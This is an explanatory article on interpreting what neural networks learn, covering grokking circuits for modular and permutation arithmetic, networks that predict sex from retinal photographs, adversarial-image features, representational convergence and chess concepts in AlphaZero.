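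AI has already done some more demanding explaining, though. The first geometric account of the Jacobian counterexample came partly from an AI system, although Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues write that such systems in general do not explain their answers. Andy Jiang posted the account on X on 20 July, a day before Tao's digestion, and van Dobben de Bruyn reports that Jiang had found it using AI. It already contained the condition on the slice that van Dobben de Bruyn, without using AI, later proved to be necessary as well as sufficient. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Gao says that the main idea of his paper was his own and that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing.

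In the HRT case, ChatGPT had suggested the simpler argument, without a fixed number of shifts, during the initial search. The researchers asked it for an explicit example instead and left the simpler argument out of the first version of their paper.

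## Small networks trained on arithmetic and groups, and rival accounts of what they learned

Researchers have to work out what the numbers in a neural network represent, whereas each line of a machine proof is an explicit statement. To make this easier, several research teams have trained small networks on mathematical tasks that people understand completely, so that they could run every possible input and compare what they found inside the network with known mathematics.

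*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, a network that learned to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, with 113 subtracted from any sum of 113 or more, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

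The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind chatbots. It starts by converting each number into a list of 128 learned values, called an embedding. The full table has 14,464 entries with no visible meaning. Nanda and colleagues analyzed it with a Fourier transform, which breaks a series of values into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were present to a significant degree, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

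### Addition as rotation

Each frequency $k$ arranges the numbers around a circle, with the number $a$ at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 360^\circ \times k/113$. For frequency 14, adding one to a number moves it 44.6° around the circle. The embedding stores the angle as a cosine and a sine:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 242.1° | −0.468 | −0.884 |
| 60 | 156.1° | −0.914 | 0.405 |

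To add the numbers, the network adds their angles, which we can call α and β, using the identities that many people learn at school:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

Here the cosine formula gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) ≈ 0.786, and the matching sine formula gives about 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, the angle at which 17 lies on the circle. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ as $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.

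With a single frequency, the scores are too close together. The numbers 9 and 25 are 3.2° from 17 on this circle, so they score 0.998, and a small error could give either the highest score. But they are further from 17 on some other circles. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 and the next highest numbers, 1 and 33, score only 2.6.

This formula, with a separate weight for each frequency, accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$, so the formula is far shorter than a list of them.

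The interventions were convincing too. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When they instead removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the cosines and sines of the five key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

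Knowing the method let them track its key frequencies during training. They found that the network began to develop the method after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before its accuracy on new pairs jumped. They still could not predict when the jump would come.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same idea in a recurrent network, again with interventions showing that the frequencies matter for accuracy.

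### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can arrange numbers in the same circles but add them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which controls how much each input contributes at each step. In the other, they fixed the attention so that all inputs contributed equally. Both networks learned the task and had circular embeddings.

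Zhong and colleagues call the method of adding angles the "clock". The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which attention makes possible. They concluded that the network with fixed attention used another method, the "pizza", which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

On a 12-hour dial, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 3, which add up to 4, lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 12 and 4, which also add up to 4 on the dial, lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 9, another pair with this sum, lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line from 2 to 8. Each possible sum has its own line, and the areas around the lines look like thin slices of pizza. The network can find the right slice using only absolute values, which its neurons can easily compute.

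The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other. Both 5 + 11 and 1 + 7 have their midpoint at the centre of the dial, but the sums are 4 and 8. This weakness appears in the formula for the pizza's scores, which has an extra factor that shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite positions:

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues used the differences between the methods to tell the networks apart:

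| Test | Fixed attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| How little the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| How similarly the scores respond to small changes in either input's embedding | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

They also kept one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula 75 per cent. Someone who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted 75 per cent as a reasonable fit and attributed the rest to noise.

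Many other networks may use neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, and the researchers left these unexplained.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether the clock and the pizza are separate. They downloaded the two original networks and plotted the combined inputs to all neurons that shared a frequency. The clock network's points filled a disc, as the pizza network's did. They would have lain on the edge of a circle if the clock network had already added the angles at this stage. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. However, they examined the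 inputs to the first layer of neurons, while Zhong and colleagues mostly tested the final scores, so the two networks may start in the same way and differ later.

### Combining permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks that learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and performing any two in succession gives the same result as one of the 120. The networks were given two permutations and had to name the result. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which returns to this task, points out that the test pairs are new combinations of permutations already seen in training, so a network can succeed only by learning the rule for combining them.

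Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks using group representations. A group representation assigns a matrix, or table of numbers, to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. (Representations inside a network are something different.) The simplest example assigns each permutation a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones that shows where each object goes.

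According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices of both inputs and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. With 5 × 5 matrices, this sum counts the objects that return to where they started, so it reaches five only for the correct answer. The network they studied most closely used a more compact 4 × 4 version, called the standard representation, and also the sign representation, which is either 1 or −1. The method for addition modulo 113 is a special case in which the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations.

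The evidence resembled that for modular addition. The standard and sign representations explained 85 per cent of the variance in the scores, and discarding the other 15 per cent reduced the loss. Deleting the neurons' activity along the directions for the product of the standard matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. Instead, they found that most neurons responded to whole sets of permutations called cosets. For example, the 120 permutations divide into five cosets of 24, depending on where they move the object in place 5.

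Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. This happens only if the first permutation moves the object to some intermediate place and the second moves whatever is there to place 1. The neuron adds two values:

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the first permutation moves the object in place 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
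| Value if the second permutation moves the object here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The values cancel exactly when the two intermediate places are the same. If the first permutation moves the object to place 2 and the second takes its object from place 1, the sum is 2 and the neuron becomes active, which rules out every answer that moves 5 to 1. Neurons of this type set negative sums to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and testing all of them identifies the permutation.

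Stander and colleagues supported this account with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two values reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both did no harm. They also replaced the function that sets negative sums to zero with one that makes them positive. On their account, this should make each neuron a better test and lower the loss. The loss did fall, and they argue that the account based on matrices gives no reason to expect this.

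### Testing the two accounts

Both teams had correctly described individual neurons. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, noticed that the matrices of the standard representation rearrange five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, just as the permutations rearrange five objects. The neurons' values come from these arrows, so they fit a single representation and are also constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues also proved that any function with both properties must have this form.

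Their account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one that also uses 4 × 4 matrices, a difference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of arrows. The standard representation needs at least five arrows, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten arrows, and therefore 100 neurons.

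Wu and colleagues tested the accounts more strictly by turning them into proofs. They wrote programs that use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 inputs. A good explanation should guarantee a high minimum accuracy in less time than checking every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour this kind of test because it measures accuracy and simplicity together.

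An account based on cosets alone gave no guarantee of accuracy for any of the 100 networks. The unified account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of them, and checking it took about a third as long as a full check. It gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks, and many of these deviated from the account, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it requires.

The researchers warn that a low guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, since the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. But they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset method, and the results changed in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, the original results did little to confirm it.

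*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) extends cosets to addition. In ordinary arithmetic, a coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number below 91 is in both cosets. This doesn't work for 113, because it is prime. But a neuron with frequency 14 responds similarly to numbers that are close together on its circle, such as 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different approximate coset, and only the correct answer is in all of them.

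This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. By McCracken and colleagues' formula, four random frequencies give the correct answer at least a 50% chance of winning by a tenth of the maximum score in addition modulo 113. For a modulus of a million, 12 are enough. The predicted number grows logarithmically with the modulus, and the number in trained networks grew at about the same rate. However, networks with a single layer and no learned embeddings use nearly every possible frequency, and the researchers do not know why.

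*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how networks arrive at these solutions. It builds on *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which covered addition only. He, Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, training almost always leads each neuron to a single irreducible representation, meaning one that cannot be split into smaller ones. For addition, this is a single frequency, the one that was strongest in the neuron at the start. This helps explain why networks with different random starting weights end up with different frequencies. But the theorem assumes that neurons square their inputs and that the network trains on every pair, so it does not explain how a network generalises to new pairs. Nor does it show that neurons respond to cosets.

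### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of training on text, and their representations of numbers contain circles too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a helix, a circle stretched along a line, which can encode a number's size as well as its remainder. They propose that the models add using a version of the clock method, and found that intervening on the helix affected the models' answers.

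*Close enough?* (2026) describes a different account from Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single symbol. This finding may be compatible with the helix, since a circle that repeats every ten numbers encodes the units digit. Another account is that errors in long additions are often off by one because a little noise can push a carry over the boundary between two digits.

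A familiar concept can also be the wrong explanation of what a model computes. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts such as months, rather than the 12-step circle people might expect. The researchers traced part of the calculation to 28 neurons. But they had to multiply their changes to the activations by ten to steer the answers, which suggests that the features they changed do not fully control the result.

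Finding a circle in a model also does not show that the model uses it for addition. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models can encode numbers in similar ways and still differ in how those encodings function. When a model learns to add numbers split into three-digit pieces, it must compute sums modulo 1,000, and circles appear. If each number is a single piece, several strategies work, and whether circles appear depends on the training algorithm and chance.

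### Existing concepts and rival names

Sines, group representations and cosets were standard mathematics long before anyone trained these networks, but researchers still had to think of looking for them. Chughtai and colleagues trace their project to a conversation at a party, where someone saw the connection between permutations and representation theory. Stander and colleagues first noticed that their networks concentrated on particular representations, and found the cosets only after plotting the values that neurons receive. The existing vocabulary was still not quite enough, so later researchers had to introduce approximate cosets and a name for the sets of arrows.

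Finding one concept that fits does not rule out others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows this with a tiny network that decides whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers found several algorithms that passed the same causal tests, and several places in the network where each could be located. A related problem in language models is that training a feature dictionary twice can produce different features.

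Rival accounts sometimes describe the same structure in two ways, as Tao's and Speyer's explanations of the Jacobian counterexample do. The same is largely true of the representation and coset accounts. But the clock and pizza accounts make different predictions, and the most useful tests were of those differences. With only one circle left, the pizza network should fail on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other, and the clock network should not. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern.

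## Image patterns that networks use and people do not notice

Networks can tell whether a patient is male or female from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. No person can do this, so researchers have nothing to compare the network with, whereas they can compare a network that does arithmetic with mathematics they already know.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks at Google on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including age, blood pressure, smoking and sex. The usual measure of success for predicting sex is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the network gives a random photograph from a man a higher score for maleness than a random photograph from a woman. Guessing gives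 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached an AUC of 0.97 on two groups of patients outside the training data.

People sometimes report an AUC of 0.97 as 97 per cent accuracy, which is too high. If the scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, the network classifies about 91 per cent of single photographs correctly.

*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Other groups have since confirmed that the signal exists, though with lower scores. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 on a mixed group of patients. *The German National Cohort* (Roa, Beuse and colleagues, 2026) reported results for seven kinds of network trained on photographs of German adults.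 All seven had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.92 and classified 82 to 84 per cent of photographs correctly.

### From heat maps to measurements

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps that highlight the parts of a photograph that most influenced their networks' predictions. Eye doctors looked at 100 photographs with these maps, without knowing what each network was predicting. When a network was predicting sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

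But the maps came from separate networks that were smaller and less accurate than the one with the AUC of 0.97. That network may have relied on something else. A heat map also shows only a location. The disc has a size, shape, colour and edge, any of which could differ between men and women. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, had the same difficulty with images from patients whose diabetes had damaged their eyes. Their maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the disc and outer blood vessels in men, but the researchers could not say which features the network used there.

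The same group had already tried to get further with healthy eyes in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023). They used pictures of a network's behaviour only as a source of ideas, which they then tested on real eyes. Besides heat maps, they used a program that alters a photograph to make the network more confident that the eye is male or female. The "male" versions repeatedly gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges.

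The researchers used these pictures to list 14 measurable differences between male and female eyes. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine were statistically significant. They then tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five remained significant. The blood vessels in male eyes have a greater total length, more branches and more nodes (the points that connect the branches). They also cover more of the upper retina on the temple side, and the area around the optic disc is darker.

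On the first 100 photographs, men had clearly larger optic discs than women, by 0.71 standard deviations. In a second round of testing, on the next 400, the difference shrank to 0.12 and could easily have been chance.

The differences that remained are also small. Men had 349 nodes on average and women had 333, with a standard deviation of about 55 in both groups. If the node counts follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man's eye would have more nodes than a randomly chosen woman's eye only about 58 per cent of the time.

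### Teaching people to see it

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 eye doctors and 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. In each of 100 trials, participants saw one male and one female eye side by side and had to choose the male one. The doctors were right 51.6 per cent of the time and the others 52.0 per cent, so neither group did better than guessing.

In about 15 minutes of training, participants saw an illustrated presentation on the differences and practised on 50 pairs with feedback. They then repeated the test without feedback. The doctors' score rose to 65.9 per cent and the other group's to 66.2 per cent, so the doctors' experience with retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to the sexing of day-old chicks. People thought that skill required long experience until researchers described one simple feature to beginners, who then did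 as well as the professionals.

This comes close to passing the fourth test from the introduction, whether a person can learn the concept and use it. However, everyone who practised with feedback also heard about the differences, so we cannot tell how much the descriptions helped. A rough calculation suggests that the descriptions do not fully explain the result. If the five differences were independent, using all of them perfectly would pick out the male eye in about 65 per cent of pairs. The real figure should be lower because the differences overlap: vessels with more branches also tend to have more nodes and a greater total length. So people did slightly better than the five measurements should allow. They may have learned something else from the practice pairs, or the test pairs may have been easier than average.

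It is also unclear whether the network uses these five properties. Delavari and colleagues showed that real eyes differ in these ways, but they did not, for example, darken the area around the disc in a photograph and check whether the network became more likely to answer "male".

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, combined 42 measurements that eye doctors already use, including the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the disc and the colours around it. They had previously found that women have more oval discs, vessels closer to the centre of the retina, and a greener colour around the disc. The combination ranks about 80 per cent of pairs correctly in people over 40. Delavari and colleagues object that an early study in this series tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without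 allowing for chance findings, and that the networks may not use any of them.

The people in the experiment had to choose between a male and a female eye, which is exactly what an AUC measures, so we can put all these results on one scale:

| | Male–female pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Eye doctors before training (Delavari and colleagues) | 52% |
| Eye doctors after training (Delavari and colleagues) | 66% |
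| The network that suggested the differences (Delavari and colleagues) | 66% and 73% on two sets |
| 42 clinical measurements (Yamashita and colleagues) | 80% |
| Seven networks on German adults (Roa and colleagues) | 90–92% |
| Google's network (Poplin and colleagues) | 97% |

The studies used different photographs, so small differences between their results mean little. But trained people do about as well as the weak network that the hypotheses came from, and much worse than the best networks. Delavari and colleagues had only 3,306 training photographs, while Google had about 1.8 million. A more accurate network might have led to better hypotheses.

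No one has yet identified what accounts for the rest of the signal. Roa and colleagues measured several standard properties, such as the width of arteries relative to veins, and found only small differences between the sexes. Retinal thickness is one candidate. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women have thinner retinas, even after adjusting for eye length. Munk and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.90 with three-dimensional scans, which show thickness, compared with 0.80 with photographs. But nobody has shown that a flat photograph contains enough information about thickness to matter.

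Yamashita and colleagues also tried to turn the signal into a reusable concept. Their "fundus sex index" runs from 0 for the most masculine retinas to 1 for the most feminine, and can be used to compare people of the same sex. Women with high blood pressure had a slightly higher index than other women (0.68 against 0.63). However, when the researchers analysed sex, age, smoking and illness together, only sex had a significant relationship with the index, so it does not yet reliably predict anything else.

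### Adversarial images

People can learn to see part of the difference between male and female retinas, but networks may also use patterns too faint for anyone to see. The evidence for this comes from adversarial images, which are altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, shows a well-known example in which an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda, but the network classifies it as a gibbon.

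To make such an image, a program calculates whether each pixel should be slightly brighter or darker to raise the score of the wrong answer, then changes all the pixels at once. Even a 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each change adds only 0.001 to the score for "gibbon", together they add about 3.

Many researchers regarded this as a fault in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the alterations contain patterns that really do help to classify images. They use "feature" for any calculation $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. Suppose the task is to tell dogs from cats, with $y = 1$ for dogs and $y = -1$ for cats. A feature is useful if it agrees with the correct answer on average:

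$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

for some positive number ρ. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst alteration δ from a permitted range, such as changes too small to notice:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

for some positive γ. For example, a measure of fur texture might average 0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cats, which makes it useful. If an invisible alteration can always push it by 0.5 in the wrong direction, the worst-case average is −0.2. The texture is then a useful but non-robust feature.

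Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn from such features alone:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another category, such as cat.
2. Alter the image almost imperceptibly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
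5. Test the new network on normal images with correct labels.

To a person, most of this training set looks mislabelled. The new networks nevertheless did well on normal images. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and on a version of the larger ImageNet collection with nine broad categories:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
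| Normal images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new category chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent. The last row has the lowest scores but is the best evidence, because the fixed rule gives every image in a category, such as dogs, the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes would get nearly every normal image wrong. The correct answers must therefore come from patterns in the alterations that also occur in normal images of the new category. This would also explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns.

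These patterns are good candidates for the unnoticed distinctions that Wolfram imagined inside an image classifier.

### Useful patterns or artefacts

The experiment shows that some adversarial images contain useful patterns, but not that all of them do. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that exploit accidents of a particular network. They fool that network but usually not others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about normal images.

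The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed in 2020 that the useful patterns may be artefacts, systematic by-products of how networks process images. Artefacts can still be informative. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact of the camera, and someone who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was, though it might be mistaken for an object in the sky by someone who doesn't. On this view, we need a theory of the artefacts that networks produce before we can decide which patterns deserve scientific study. Räz likewise leaves open whether an adversarial image shows a failure to represent anything, a useful pattern or an artefact.

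Freiesleben accepts that networks learn reliable concepts that people do not use, and speculates that these far outnumber human concepts. He counts a concept as human if at least one person can use it and communicate about it. By this definition, the five retinal differences became human concepts when Delavari and colleagues described them, but nobody has yet described the patterns in the relabelled images. He also thinks that networks make a real mistake on adversarial images, because a panda's shape should count for more than its altered fur, even if the fur does resemble a gibbon's.

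In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the patterns are useful outside ordinary classification. They point out that a network can also learn to rely on a meaningless mark if someone adds it to all the training images of one category, so a pattern may help a network classify images without containing much information about them. They argue that a truly useful pattern should also help with other ways of learning from images.

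Li and colleagues used a different kind of training set from the relabelling experiment. To make each image, a program starts with random noise and adjusts it until an existing network responds with nearly the same activations as it does to a real photograph. If the network was trained to resist adversarial images, the result has recognisable edges and colours. If it had ordinary training, the result looks like noise to people, and Li and colleagues treat it as containing only non-robust features.

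They then trained new networks on both sets in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which use no labels, the network learns to match altered copies of the same image, fill in missing patches, or remove noise. They then added a simple classifier to each network and compared its accuracy with that of the same method on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the recognisable images gave at least 79 per cent of the normal accuracy with every method. The noise-like images worked well for ordinary training with labels but gave only 31 per cent of the normal accuracy with the worst method. Adversarial images made to fool networks trained by one method also rarely fooled networks trained by another.

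Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for a particular way of training. Their work is good evidence that the patterns have narrow uses, and so do badly on the test of recurrence, but it does not show that the patterns are missing from normal images. A faint texture that mainly helps separate dogs from cats is of little use to a network that learns to fill in missing patches, even if it is present in the images. The relabelling experiment shows that such textures, or something like them, exist in unaltered images.

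The distinction between the two kinds of feature is also less clear than it first seemed. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on the recognisable images produces networks that resist adversarial alterations. Li and colleagues found that this resistance was limited under stronger attacks and mostly disappeared with the other training methods.

The dispute is still open. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial images to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with each other. If this is right, an alteration could work by exploiting the interference, and we would learn more from the pixel pattern about how the network stores its features than about dogs or cats.

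### Whether people are completely blind to the patterns

People may respond to these alterations a little without noticing. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of a picture, for example of a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. One version had been altered to make networks more likely to label it "cat". Neither version looked like a cat, and people had unlimited time to choose.

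People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more than half the time, so the alteration affected them. It did so even when no colour value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

So at least some of the patterns that affect networks also affect human vision, which counts against the idea that they are purely artefacts of the networks. But the effect on people is small, while the same alterations can completely change a network's answer. The participants also could not say what they were responding to, so they had not acquired a concept. They were like the eye doctors before training, except that nobody has yet found a description that would help them improve.

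### Whether networks agree with each other

Patterns would be more worth naming if separately trained networks kept learning the same ones. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which motivates the work on natural latents, predicts roughly that they will. To test this prediction, researchers need a way to compare two networks' internals.

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same $n$ images and, for each network, make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of images. They don't compare the networks neuron by neuron, because two networks can store the same information in different directions. If both networks have similar activations for cats and dogs but different ones for lorries, the tables will agree even if no two neurons match.

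A common score for this agreement is centred kernel alignment. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables, after subtracting the averages, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale. Another method compares only close neighbours. For each image, it lists the ten images with the most similar activations in each network and calculates the share that appears in both lists. With 1,001 images, two unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance.

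*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) uses the second kind of measure. It proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world that produces the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the paper's analogy, images and texts are different shadows of the same things, so networks that learn enough from either should end up with similar representations.

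Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find a good one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. In support, they found that vision networks that perform well on many tasks resemble each other more than weaker ones do. They also compared vision networks given pictures with language models given captions, checking whether both placed the same items close together as neighbours. Better language models had more neighbours in common with the vision networks. The highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is well above chance but means that most neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong or weak agreement.

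A more demanding test is to translate one model's representations into another's. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* for models that turn a text into a list of numbers. Their program never saw the same text in both models' representations, so it could learn only from the overall arrangement of each set. In the best cases, the translated lists had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Such similarity would be impossible if the two arrangements were unrelated. However, the models had all learned from text, so the result is weaker evidence of convergence between very different kinds of data.

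Other work casts doubt on the scores themselves. Suppose two networks produce completely random activations for $n$ images, with $d$ neurons each. Each image is then similar to itself, and its similarity to any other image is a small random number of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. If we set an image's similarity to itself at 1, the top of the fraction above is about $n$ and the bottom is about $n + n^2/d$, so the score is about

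$$\frac{d}{d+n}$$

With 1,000 images, the similarity score between unrelated networks is 0.09 for networks with 100 neurons but 0.8 for networks with 4,000. Wider networks can therefore appear to converge even when they have nothing in common.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffled the inputs so that the two networks' activations no longer belonged to the same items, measured how high the scores were by chance, and adjusted the real scores accordingly. After this correction, most of the convergence in measures of the overall arrangement disappeared. Similarity in which items were close neighbours remained, even between vision and language networks. So networks seem to place the same items near each other, but there is much less evidence that they arrange items the same way overall.

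Even if networks agreed strongly with one another, they might not agree with people. All seven kinds of network that Roa and colleagues trained could tell male from female retinas about equally well, while eye doctors who had not been trained for the task were guessing. Networks that misclassify the same adversarial images may also share a pattern that people hardly respond to. Li and colleagues found that such images rarely transfer between networks trained by different methods, so networks may share some patterns because they learned in the same way rather than because those patterns are the natural way to divide up the world.

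## Chess ideas found inside AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Chess players have named many concepts over the centuries, and computers now beat even the best players. Researchers can therefore check how much of a superhuman program's knowledge matches these concepts, and whether experts can learn some of the rest. Much of this work concerns AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games.

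AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and a prediction of the game's result. The search tries out sequences of moves and replies, using the network to choose which moves to explore and to judge the resulting positions. The move chosen after the search is usually better than the move the network initially rated most probable.

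AlphaZero starts training with random weights and no built-in rule that a queen is worth more than a pawn. It plays games against itself, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to the moves the search ranked highest, and its predictions closer to the actual results. A better network makes the next searches better, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

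### Human concepts in a self-taught network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched the network's activations for concepts that chess players already use. They defined a concept as any quantity that a program can calculate from a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They wrote 116 of these and added the components of the score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position. Stockfish's programmers had built in ideas such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move).

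To look for a concept, they used a probe, a simple formula that tries to calculate the concept from the activations of one layer:

$$g(z) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n + b$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_n$ are the activations. The researchers fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probe on other positions. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. If such a simple formula works, the network must already have calculated most of the concept by that layer.

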